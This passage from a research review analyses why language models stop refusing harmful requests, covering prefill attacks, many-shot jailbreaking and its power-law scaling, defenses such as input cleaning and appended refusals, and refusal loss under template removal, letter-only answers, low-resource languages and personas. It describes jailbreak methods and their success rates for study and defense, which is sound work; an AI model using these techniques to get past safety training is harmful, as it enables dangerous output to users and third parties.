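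This shows that the early state of the reply strongly influences whether the model refuses, but not that the prefill inhibited that state. The vector came from replies in which the model was already writing a refusal, so adding it pushes the model toward writing one. As with the earlier steering experiments, a strong enough push would produce a refusal whether the prefill had weakened refusal or only outweighed it.

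### The base-model control

Kwon's most informative experiment removes the prefill's influence instead of adding a push toward refusal. Kwon blocked the model's attention to the prefilled words for roughly the first half of the generated reply and left the rest of the computation in place. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other words in the prompt.

In the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusal from 3 to 24 percent and lowered harmful content from 51 to 18 percent. Under the control, refusal was 1 percent and harmful content was 50 percent. Blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply also had almost no effect. The model therefore depends specifically on the prefilled words, mainly at the start of its reply.

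One possible explanation is that the prefilled words were inhibiting refusal, so blocking them released it. Another is that they were sustaining the harmful text, so without them the chat model drifted from it and fell back on refusing. A base model can help distinguish these explanations because it should have little or no refusal to release. If the prefill works mainly by inhibiting refusal, blocking it in a base model should change little.

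The base model responded much as the chat model had. Harmful content fell from 64 to 25 percent, a slightly larger drop than the chat model's, and neither the control nor blocking attention later in the reply had much effect. Kwon repeated the test on the 7B base model, where harmful content fell from 68 to 30 percent, compared with 66 percent in the control.

So most of the prefill's effect on the reply seems to come from ordinary text continuation. This is the best evidence so far against explaining every jailbreak as a cue that inhibits refusal. Another of Kwon's results also supports the continuation explanation. When the fixed opening introduced an unrelated, harmless subject, the model continued with that subject and neither refused the harmful request nor gave harmful instructions.

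The control has two gaps. The model predicts its first new token from the last prefilled one, before the blocking can take effect, so the experiment only tests what keeps the harmful reply going. The base model may also have already had some tendency to refuse, as the earlier Qwen base model in *Base LLMs refuse too* did. Developers don't always train base models only on web text. The pretraining data for Qwen2, for instance, included instruction examples. An older base model would be a cleaner test. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public text collection, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests.

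### The part specific to safety training

Kwon did find one difference between the chat and base models. Blocking attention to the prefill made the compliant continuation less likely in both, but in the chat model 0.24 of the lost probability moved to words that begin a refusal, compared with 0.03 in the base model.

This eightfold difference looks larger than it is, because the chat model had less probability to redistribute. The chat model's compliant continuation lost 5.6 percentage points, and about 1.3 of them went to refusal words. The base model's compliant continuation lost 17 points, and about 0.5 of them went to refusal words. Safety training appears to make refusal more likely, but only slightly by this measure.

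It is not yet clear what produces that pull. The prefill might inhibit a refusal signal that returns when the inhibition stops, or refusal might be the chat model's next most likely continuation. Kwon traced the effect through the early MLPs and found that they helped sustain compliance in both models but carried almost none of the extra pull toward refusal. This rules out the early MLPs as the main location of the extra pull but does not identify its cause.

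The strict version of outweighed refusal also requires the refusal signal to keep its full strength, and Kwon did not measure this cleanly. Activity along the harm direction at the start of the reply fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the prefill. But a harmless opening on the same requests lowered it further, to −0.82, so the measure partly reflects the words at that position. A prefill may therefore take up the place where the refusal would have started, rather than overpower a refusal that is already active.

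*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence of competition. It examines a related attack, which exploits the tendency to continue text, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers switched off certain attention heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they called continuation heads. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded against Llama 58 percent of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered this to 16 percent, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92 percent.

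The researchers labeled these heads by their effect on the attack success rate, which safety heads lower and continuation heads raise. A "continuation head" could raise that rate by strengthening the continuation or by inhibiting refusal. To tell which, the researchers would have to amplify the continuation heads and measure whether the refusal signal falls. The safety heads mainly helped recognize harm in Llama, while in Qwen they mainly helped produce the refusal.

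### Larger models and longer openings

Kwon's main experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and one result changed in a larger model, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. Blocking attention to the prefill still removed harmful content, but it didn't bring back refusals, which stayed at about 20 percent. The harmful text still depends on the prefill, but what replaces it seems to vary by model.

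Large models are also vulnerable to prefill attacks. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models and found that larger ones were generally no more resistant. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted short prefills better than most models, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text.

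Zhang and colleagues restored refusal by inserting the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the harmful reply, without editing any activations. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. In open models, a probe on the inserted markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5 percent accuracy, while a probe on the last generated word did worse.

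The information that the reply is harmful is therefore available throughout, but refusal mostly begins at the start of a turn. This resembles the puzzle jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model could not refuse until it began a new sentence. The markers also interrupt the text, and in Kwon's experiments an interruption alone could restore refusal. However, the method caused few refusals on harmless tasks, so the markers seem to restore a response to harm rather than a general tendency to decline.

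More capable models may also react to the prefill itself. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues) tested whether models can tell that someone has altered their earlier messages, and found the ability inconsistent and rarely apparent in normal conversation. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) warns that this ability could undermine safety tests that rely on prefilling. If a model refuses because it has noticed the inserted words, the test no longer isolates the model's response to the harmful request.

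## Many-shot attacks in scaling experiments and theory

Many-shot jailbreaking places examples of harmful compliance before the request, whereas a prefill comes after it. The examples can therefore influence every later step, including whether the model recognizes the harm, so a failure to recognize it could again explain why the attack works. The attack is also convenient to study because researchers can vary its strength by adding a few examples at a time and plot how the model's behavior changes.

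### From 5 examples to 256

The attack became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. During 2023, the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The experiments used three kinds of questions. Some asked for harmful help, for instance with weapons or disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, where the harmful answer is the one a person with that trait would give. The rest were harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples.

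Requests for harmful help took more examples. These are the shares of such requests that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully, according to a classifier that was about 98 percent accurate on replies the researchers had labeled by hand:

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
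| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results for Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack fails with 5 examples and succeeds consistently with 256. "Consistently" best describes the results for insults, since Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90 percent of the time after 256. With harmful requests, it avoided a harmful answer in 27 to 61 percent of cases at 205 examples, though the rate of harmful answers was still rising.

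The examples also had to be varied. When the final request involved deception, examples only from the discrimination category failed, while examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. For most other target categories, leaving out examples from the target's own category weakened the attack, but adding more examples still strengthened it. Variety matters possibly because examples on a single topic fit an assistant that complies only with requests on that topic as well as they fit one that complies with everything, while varied examples fit only an assistant that complies with everything.

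### The power law

The researchers also measured how likely each model was to produce a particular harmful answer. This measure can detect a change even when the model almost never gives the answer. On all three kinds of question, the results followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$P$ is the probability of the harmful answer after $n$ examples, and the left side is the loss, averaged over many requests. The loss is lower when the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets the height of the curve, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the floor it approaches. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with $C$ setting its intercept and $\alpha$ its slope.

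Suppose that $K = 0$, $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and that an attack succeeds once the loss falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37 percent. The attack then needs $C^{1/\alpha}$ examples. The last column assumes 300 tokens per example, roughly the size in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

| $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 30,000 |
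| 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 3 million |

Doubling $C$ makes the attack four times as long, while halving $\alpha$ makes it a hundred times as long. If $\alpha$ were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary alignment training, with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Training raised the intercept but didn't reduce the exponent. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer without examples, but adding examples still made one more likely. Training therefore delays the attack without stopping it, like moving from the first row of the table to the second. A delay may be enough for a model with a short context window, but combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

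Training aimed at this attack did no better. The researchers trained a model to give harmless replies after up to 10 harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. The intercept rose, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 had the same result.

After enough supervised training, examples of good behavior no longer made a good answer more likely, apparently because the model already gave one without them. Harmful examples still had their full effect on the slope. So the training strengthened the default without making the model less sensitive to the cue.

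Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents and needed fewer examples for an attack to work. This fits the general finding that larger models learn more from examples in the prompt, and it suggests that capability alone wouldn't protect a model.

The loss is an imperfect measure of refusal, however. For full-length answers to harmful requests, it ran into the hundreds, because it sums the negative log-probability of every token. Even if a model begins to comply only once in a million attempts, that reluctance adds only about 14 to the total ($\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$). Most of the loss therefore reflects how hard the exact wording is to predict, and examples in a similar style make the wording easier to predict even if refusal doesn't weaken. The one-word answers to the personality questions largely avoid this problem, and the measured rates of harmful answers show separately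 that refusals did decline.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Models can also use examples in a prompt to do better on ordinary tasks, an ability called in-context learning. Anil and colleagues measured it in the base model behind Claude 2.0, using six sets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The loss on correct answers also followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning. If so, the model picks up a pattern and continues it, much as Kwon's base model continued a prefill.

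Different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so the match is only suggestive. But the researchers also showed in a toy model that a power law can arise without any component for safety. In the toy model, one attention head reads a vector $v_i$ from each example and passes on the average:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{success}] \approx s_\infty + \frac{c}{n}$$

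As $n$ grows, the average settles near its expected value, and the success rate approaches a limit $s_\infty$. The remaining gap shrinks as $c/n$, where the constant $c$ depends on how much the examples vary. Real models can't be quite this simple, because the toy model gives every network the same exponent, while the measured exponents grew with model size.

The training results are also relevant to inhibition. In the invented example, let $C$ be 10 before safety training and 20 afterward, with $\alpha$ at 0.5. The losses are then 5 and 10 with 4 examples, and 2 and 4 with 25 examples. The gap narrows from 5 to 2, but the safety-trained model's loss is still double. If the examples had switched off whatever safety training added, the safety-trained model's curve should at some point drop to meet the curve from before safety training, which would make it steeper overall. In the targeted training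 experiments, the slope stayed about the same.

That counts against a sudden switch, at least within the 30 examples tested, but inhibition that builds up gradually could produce the same parallel lines.

### Examples as evidence about a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples as evidence. In their account, a model starts out strongly favoring its default persona, and each example makes another persona a little more plausible. They express this as the logarithm of the odds between the persona in the examples, $c$, and the default, $c'$:

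$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{\beta} + a\,m$$

The starting value $b$ is negative for a persona that post-training discourages. $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of their evidence, and $\beta$ is below 1 because later examples add less than earlier ones. The last term covers steering, which changes the model's starting assumption instead of adding evidence as the examples do. In this term, $m$ is how strongly a researcher pushes the activations toward the persona, and $a$ is the effect per unit.

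With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and no steering, the probability of the new persona changes like this:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |

The evidence builds up smoothly, but the behavior seems to change quickly when the log-odds are near zero. Adding 2 to the log-odds through steering moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16, and subtracting 2 moves it to 64.

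Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with similar-sized Qwen and Gemma models as a check. They used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, each with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Half called for a yes and half for a no, so a model couldn't match the persona by repeating one word. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted halfway points with the observed ones at 0.97.

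These correlations are less impressive than they look. The formula has four adjustable numbers, the data are averages that form smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were for new steering strengths on personas the formula had already been fitted to. The pattern also broke down under very strong steering, and in one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Most importantly, the tests did not include refusals of harmful requests, and a model can change its answer from "no" to "yes" on a personality question without overcoming a refusal.

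Even if the formula holds for harmful requests, we can't use it to determine whether refusal was inhibited or outweighed, because log-odds depend only on the difference between the tendencies to refuse and to comply.

Because the two terms add, it is less likely that inhibition works by gradually disconnecting the part of the model that steering acts on. If it did, the same amount of steering would change the log-odds less as examples accumulated. A single value of $a$ fitted the results at every length, so the examples seem to leave that part working.

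### Examples as temporary training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare the harmful examples in a many-shot prompt to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. They argue that the examples shift a model's activations much as fine-tuning on them would, except that the effect ends with the conversation.

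Their main evidence is a measurement of that shift. They took activations at the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and plotted them on a two-dimensional map built from separate harmful and harmless prompts. After one example, a harmful request was still among the harmful prompts. After 16, it was among the harmless ones, and the points for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between those two points.

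To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues work out how one small training step on $N$ harmful examples would change the activations $Z$ for a request $x$:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each example's gradient, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$, shows how to change the parameters to make that example's harmful answer more likely. The other gradient, $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$, converts that parameter change into a change in activations.

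The derivation proves less than the researchers claim. It defines the activations after reading the examples as the activations after a training step, so it shows what a training step would do, but not that reading the examples has the same effect. Earlier theoretical work on in-context learning gives some reason to expect the effects to be similar. A direct test would fine-tune the model on the same exchanges and compare the resulting shift in activations with the shift from reading them, but the researchers didn't run one.

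The formula also doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. It divides by $N$, so it averages the examples' effects instead of adding them. If all the examples had the same gradient, 32 of them would move the activations only as far as one would. The drift can grow with $N$ only if the step size $\eta$ grows too, and the derivation gives no reason why it should.

The measured drift is more informative than the theory, but it has several possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt reflect the decision to accept or refuse. A drift there could mean that the model no longer recognizes the harm, or that it recognizes the harm but no longer refuses. Chen and colleagues also didn't repeat the measurement with harmless examples, so some of the drift may come from the prompt's length or question-and-answer format.

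Neither account shows that inhibition occurs. To test for it, researchers would have to measure what activates and what suppresses the refusal features as examples accumulate, and compare the results with those from a base model.

### Content or length

The evidence suggests that the length of a 200-example prompt does not by itself explain why it weakens refusal. The clearest evidence is that the discrimination examples failed on requests about deception, even though those prompts held as many harmful exchanges as the ones that worked. Bigelow and colleagues' results also support this, because their exchanges were short and the model had to learn which answer fitted each statement.

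By contrast, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended more on the length of the context than on the content of the examples. However, its main experiments also gave the model a malicious instruction, which can act as a jailbreak by itself. A long context might strengthen such an instruction without being enough on its own.

Other work suggests that context length does not affect refusal in a consistent way. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that adding filler text changed their refusal rates unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often.

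Length can also make harm harder to detect. *LongGuard* (2026) studied guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe and don't hold conversations. As harmless filler around a harmful passage grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe samples that the classifiers caught fell from 76 to 25 percent. When the researchers instead filled the space by repeating the harmful passage, the share fell only from about 85 to 68 percent, so dilution reduced detection more than length did.

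If chat models behave similarly, dilution could explain why a long harmless document sometimes hides a harmful request. It doesn't explain the standard many-shot attack well, because nearly everything in that prompt is harmful. The repeated-passage result is more comparable to that attack, and length had a smaller effect there.

### Defenses

Some defenses add text to the prompt, some remove text from it, and others retrain the model. Anil and colleagues tried two additions on Claude 2.0. One was a warning, placed before and after the prompt, that the question might be an attempt to trick the model. The other was 20 harmful questions with refusals, placed before the prompt. Chen and colleagues added a single refused request after the user's real request.

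Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested the other two approaches, input cleaning and fine-tuning, on Llama 3.1 8B. In input cleaning, the company hosting the model strips the chat template's markers from the user's text, so invented exchanges no longer look like real ones and an attacker has to use imitation markers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal.

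| Defense | Source | Examples in attack | Harmful without defense | Harmful with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before and after | Anil and colleagues | 205 | 61% | 2% |
| 20 refusals before | Anil and colleagues | 205 | 61% | 54% |
| Input cleaning | Ackerman and Panickssery | 48 | 44–46% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | Ackerman and Panickssery | 48 | 44–46% | 2% |
| One refusal after | Chen and colleagues | 32 or 64 | 63.5% | 4.2% |

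The studies used different models, requests and judges, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The figures for input cleaning and fine-tuning are for one of three sets of harmful requests, and the ranges reflect two judges. For the single refusal, the number of examples is 32 in the main results, but a later test lists the same undefended rate at 64.

Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning flattened the slope of the power law, and on some sets of questions removed it, whereas Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning changed only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the attacks with imitation markers that they included in training. The length of the attacks used in training may matter as much. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples and tested with up to 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on 10 and tested on 30. The flat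 slope may not extend beyond the lengths in the training data. On one set of requests, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, four times what fits in the 8,192-token window they used.

The fine-tuned model learned an unfamiliar task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is encouraging because Anil and colleagues had worried that a defense might damage in-context learning if the attack depends on the same mechanisms. Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering the model's activations to strengthen its distinction between the user's text and its own, but this worked less well. Each version either failed to stop the attack or also disrupted ordinary learning from examples.

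Input cleaning worked well against harmful requests but poorly against insults, where 54 to 73 percent of replies were still inappropriate, compared with 96 to 97 percent without it. It may also work less well on more capable models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the imitation markers. Anil and colleagues found that changing the markers didn't alter the slope of the power law and seemed to make the attack more effective. When they replaced "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words, the model's representations of those words came to resemble those of the real roles within a few exchanges.

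### Where the refusal goes

Anil and colleagues' 20 refusals did much less to stop the attack than Chen and colleagues' single one, probably because of their position. When Chen and colleagues moved their refused request around in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 58.0 percent of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle of the examples, and 4.2 percent with it at the end. Part of the successful warning text also came at the end.

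Neither theory predicts this in its simple form. If every example counts equally as evidence, one refusal among 32 harmful examples should make little difference wherever it appears. The fine-tuning formula also adds up the examples without regard to their order. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training has made refusals so consistent, but then a refusal at the start of the prompt should have helped too.

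Another difficulty with their explanation is that text after the user's request can't change the activations at the request itself, so the refusal can't pull the request's representation back to where it was, as they describe. The refusal can, however, change the state in which the reply begins. When it comes at the end, the assistant has just refused, and the model may continue refusing. That would fit the prefill experiments, in which the words just before the reply strongly influenced what followed.

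Scores on ordinary tasks barely fell, even though another exchange now came after the user's request. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score went from 78.1 to 77.8 percent with the refusal in place, so the model evidently still answered the earlier question. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than 2 percentage points in both open models.

The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues scored replies mainly with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks whether a reply contains harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that such a classifier can't distinguish a real answer from harmful text copied from the examples. Some replies counted as successful attacks on undefended models may therefore have been copied text. Using a different scoring method,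 that study still found that unmodified models gave more harmful answers as the number of examples rose toward 256.

Newer and larger models resisted the attack better in Chen and colleagues' tests, even without a defense. The attack succeeded about 10 percent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its success rate rose with the number of examples against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to 10.7 percent and 12.1 percent respectively with 256 examples. The researchers tested the commercial models through their developers' services, which may apply their own filters, so the low rates don't necessarily come from the models' refusals. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results can't replace tests of the frontier models of late 2026.

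## Tests with ordinary changes of format, language and persona

Many-shot prompts, prefills and optimized suffixes are designed to defeat refusal, but models can also lose safe behavior after changes that aren't meant as attacks, such as a missing chat template, a multiple-choice format, a translation or an emotional conversation.

When refusals disappear after a change of format, language or persona, the new context may contain a cue that inhibits refusal. It may instead lack something that normally evokes refusal, such as the markers of a chat or a clear sign of harm. Or the test may not allow a refusal, for example because it asks for a single letter. Counting refusals can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can check the last one by changing the test to allow a refusal, but they need to measure the model's internals to tell the other two apart.

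### Refusals that depend on the chat template

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tested five small chat models on 75 biology prompts. Of the prompts, 23 were harmless, 30 had both legitimate and harmful uses, and 22 came close to a hazard. Gemma 4 E2B, an open model from Google, refused 65 of the 75 when they were formatted with its chat template and none when they were not.

Not all of the 65 refusals are a sign of safety. The model refused all but 10 of the prompts, and 23 of the prompts were harmless, so it must have refused at least 13 harmless ones. With the template in place, the model seems to have been reluctant to respond to biology prompts in general.

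Removing the template adds no text that could inhibit refusal, so a missing cue is the more natural explanation. It also fits the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for the chat format help activate refusal once the model has detected harm. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that safety decisions in many chat models rely heavily on information gathered at the template tokens between the request and the reply. But without the template, a chat model may also treat the prompt as a document to continue, and a refusal is an unlikely continuation. DeLeeuw does not report a comparison of the model's internal activity in the two formats, which would settle which explanation is right.

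The template may also combine several cues. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined models that distillation had made less safe, removing parts of the template step by step. No single part accounted for the loss of safety, and the effect of some parts varied between models.

The length of the reply mattered too. Gemma 4 E2B refused nothing when DeLeeuw limited replies to 80 tokens, and refused only 16 times in a run with a limit of 150. DeLeeuw concludes that a model needs enough tokens to express a refusal. This is odd, because an apology takes only a few tokens and the chat models that Qi and colleagues studied nearly always opened their refusals with one. Perhaps this model's refusals come late in the reply, or the scoring misses them when the reply is cut off. A software error had already labeled 29 of Gemma 2 2B's replies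 as refusals, and the corrected count was zero. DeLeeuw built the whole audit in one hackathon weekend. A gap of 65 to 0 is too large to be noise, but the exact counts need to be replicated.

In a follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, features that DeLeeuw had labeled as refusal features were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts while the model answered. This is what we would expect if refusal were on by default. However, DeLeeuw chose the features by a statistical contrast, and many turned out to represent general technical or governance vocabulary. They were also active on almost every prompt the model answered, at every level of hazard. DeLeeuw suspects that they detect biology. Testing harmless prompts on other subjects would help distinguish the two explanations, since a default refusal signal should be active on those too.

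### Questions that require a single letter

Tests of dangerous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, examined one such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the four options and rewording it where necessary. Llama 3.1 8B then answered each open-ended question 10 times, and Qwen3 8B answered each one 8 times.

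Llama refused in about 10 percent of its open-ended answers and Qwen in about 1 percent. With multiple choice, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually declined in the open-ended version. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they often refused in the open-ended version as on questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows, but is little evidence of whether it would share that knowledge when asked directly.

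The researchers next separated the effect of the answer options from that of the instruction to reply with one letter. They used 154 questions that Llama had refused in most of its open answers but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals and 1.7 percent of its other open answers. This probability was around 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The position of the instruction made no clear difference, and three wordings gave similar results.

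So the model can still refuse when given only the options, but the instruction to write one letter and nothing else prevents most refusals, because a model that follows it cannot also apologize. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the refusal signal did not build up inside the model either, so the restriction on output cannot be the whole explanation. In layer 11 of Llama, the activations for often-refused open questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions as multiple choice, it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

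The weak signal fits the other two explanations. The instruction to answer with a letter may inhibit refusal, or an exam-style question may never evoke much refusal. This comparison changed both the options and the instruction, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would measure the refusal direction with the options but without the instruction.

To look for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. They conclude that choosing a letter suppresses refusal.

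The experiment supports competition better than inhibition. The ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't be why the signal was weak in layer 11, because later layers can't affect earlier ones. As in Kwon's prefill experiments, refusal may have become more likely only because the competing openings became less likely. Refusal didn't return in Qwen, or when the system prompt required a letter.

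### Requests in other languages

Most safety training is in a few widely used languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested how models respond in other languages as well, using 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. The languages were sorted into four tiers by how much training text is available. The first tier includes English and Chinese, the second Arabic and Russian, the third Hindi and Swahili, and the fourth Yoruba and Zulu. Each request came in four versions, including a plain translation and one that mixed English with the other language.

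The main result is that refusal drops sharply between the second and third tiers. The table gives the share of language-version combinations in which each model mostly refused.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

In the fourth tier, Llama refused almost no requests when they were simply translated into Yoruba, Zulu or Scottish Gaelic. Aya's figures for that tier are hard to reconcile. It supposedly complied in 95 percent of the combinations, but the average success rate for plain translations was only about 35 percent.

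These numbers measure how often the models didn't refuse more than how often they gave harmful help. Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success if a classifier didn't label it a refusal. They excluded replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misunderstood the request would still count. This matters most in the fourth tier, where the models are least likely to understand what the user wants.

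A model can decline in any language, so a refusal is always possible here. Ifebi and colleagues favor the explanation that the refusal mechanism is intact but the harm signal that should trigger it doesn't reach it. In the first three tiers, probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but in the third tier the activations often didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, even the probes fell to near chance in late layers.

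The probe results are less decisive than they seem. The researchers made each harmless request by replacing the harmful words in a harmful one, so a probe could tell the two apart by detecting those words, even if the model had not understood the request as harmful. They also did not measure what suppresses refusal, and they would have found the same detectable harm signal and weak refusal signal if the language had inhibited refusal rather than failed to trigger it. A missing trigger is still the simpler explanation for the fourth tier, where the harm signal itself deteriorates.

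### Locating the default persona

A conversation can also change which character the model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. Another language model checked whether the replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the suitable replies to get a vector for each role.

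They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the first direction ran from fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. With each direction scaled from 0 to 1 between its two most extreme roles, the models' ordinary replies were 0.03 from the consultant end of the first direction, and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end of the next nine. The default persona therefore differs from the others mainly along one direction.

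Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation for ordinary replies, and $a_r$ is the vector for one of the $R$ roles that the model fully adopted. The method and its weakness are the same as for the refusal direction. The axis includes every difference between ordinary replies and role-play, such as tone and whether the model calls itself an AI.

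Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers steered two base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often completed sentences about their purpose as a therapist or consultant would, and less often as a religious figure would. Post-training may have built the Assistant on these helpful human characters.

To test the link with safety, Lu and colleagues paired 1,100 harmful questions with personas likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of them, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent without the personas. Steering toward the Assistant lowered the harmful rate significantly, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models mostly engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. The personas therefore seem to displace a whole way of answering that includes refusal.

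This fits the missing-cue reading, with the Assistant persona as the cue that normally evokes safe behavior. It doesn't rule out inhibition, because features for the new character might also suppress refusal. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found single features that researchers can steer to move a model between the Assistant and role-play personas. Most of these features were barely active in ordinary Assistant replies. Researchers could test for inhibition directly by amplifying them on a plain harmful request and measuring the refusal features.

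### Drift without an attack

Lu and colleagues also looked for movement along the axis in conversations that involved no jailbreak attempt. A second language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and mostly did so during writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern held with three different models playing the user.

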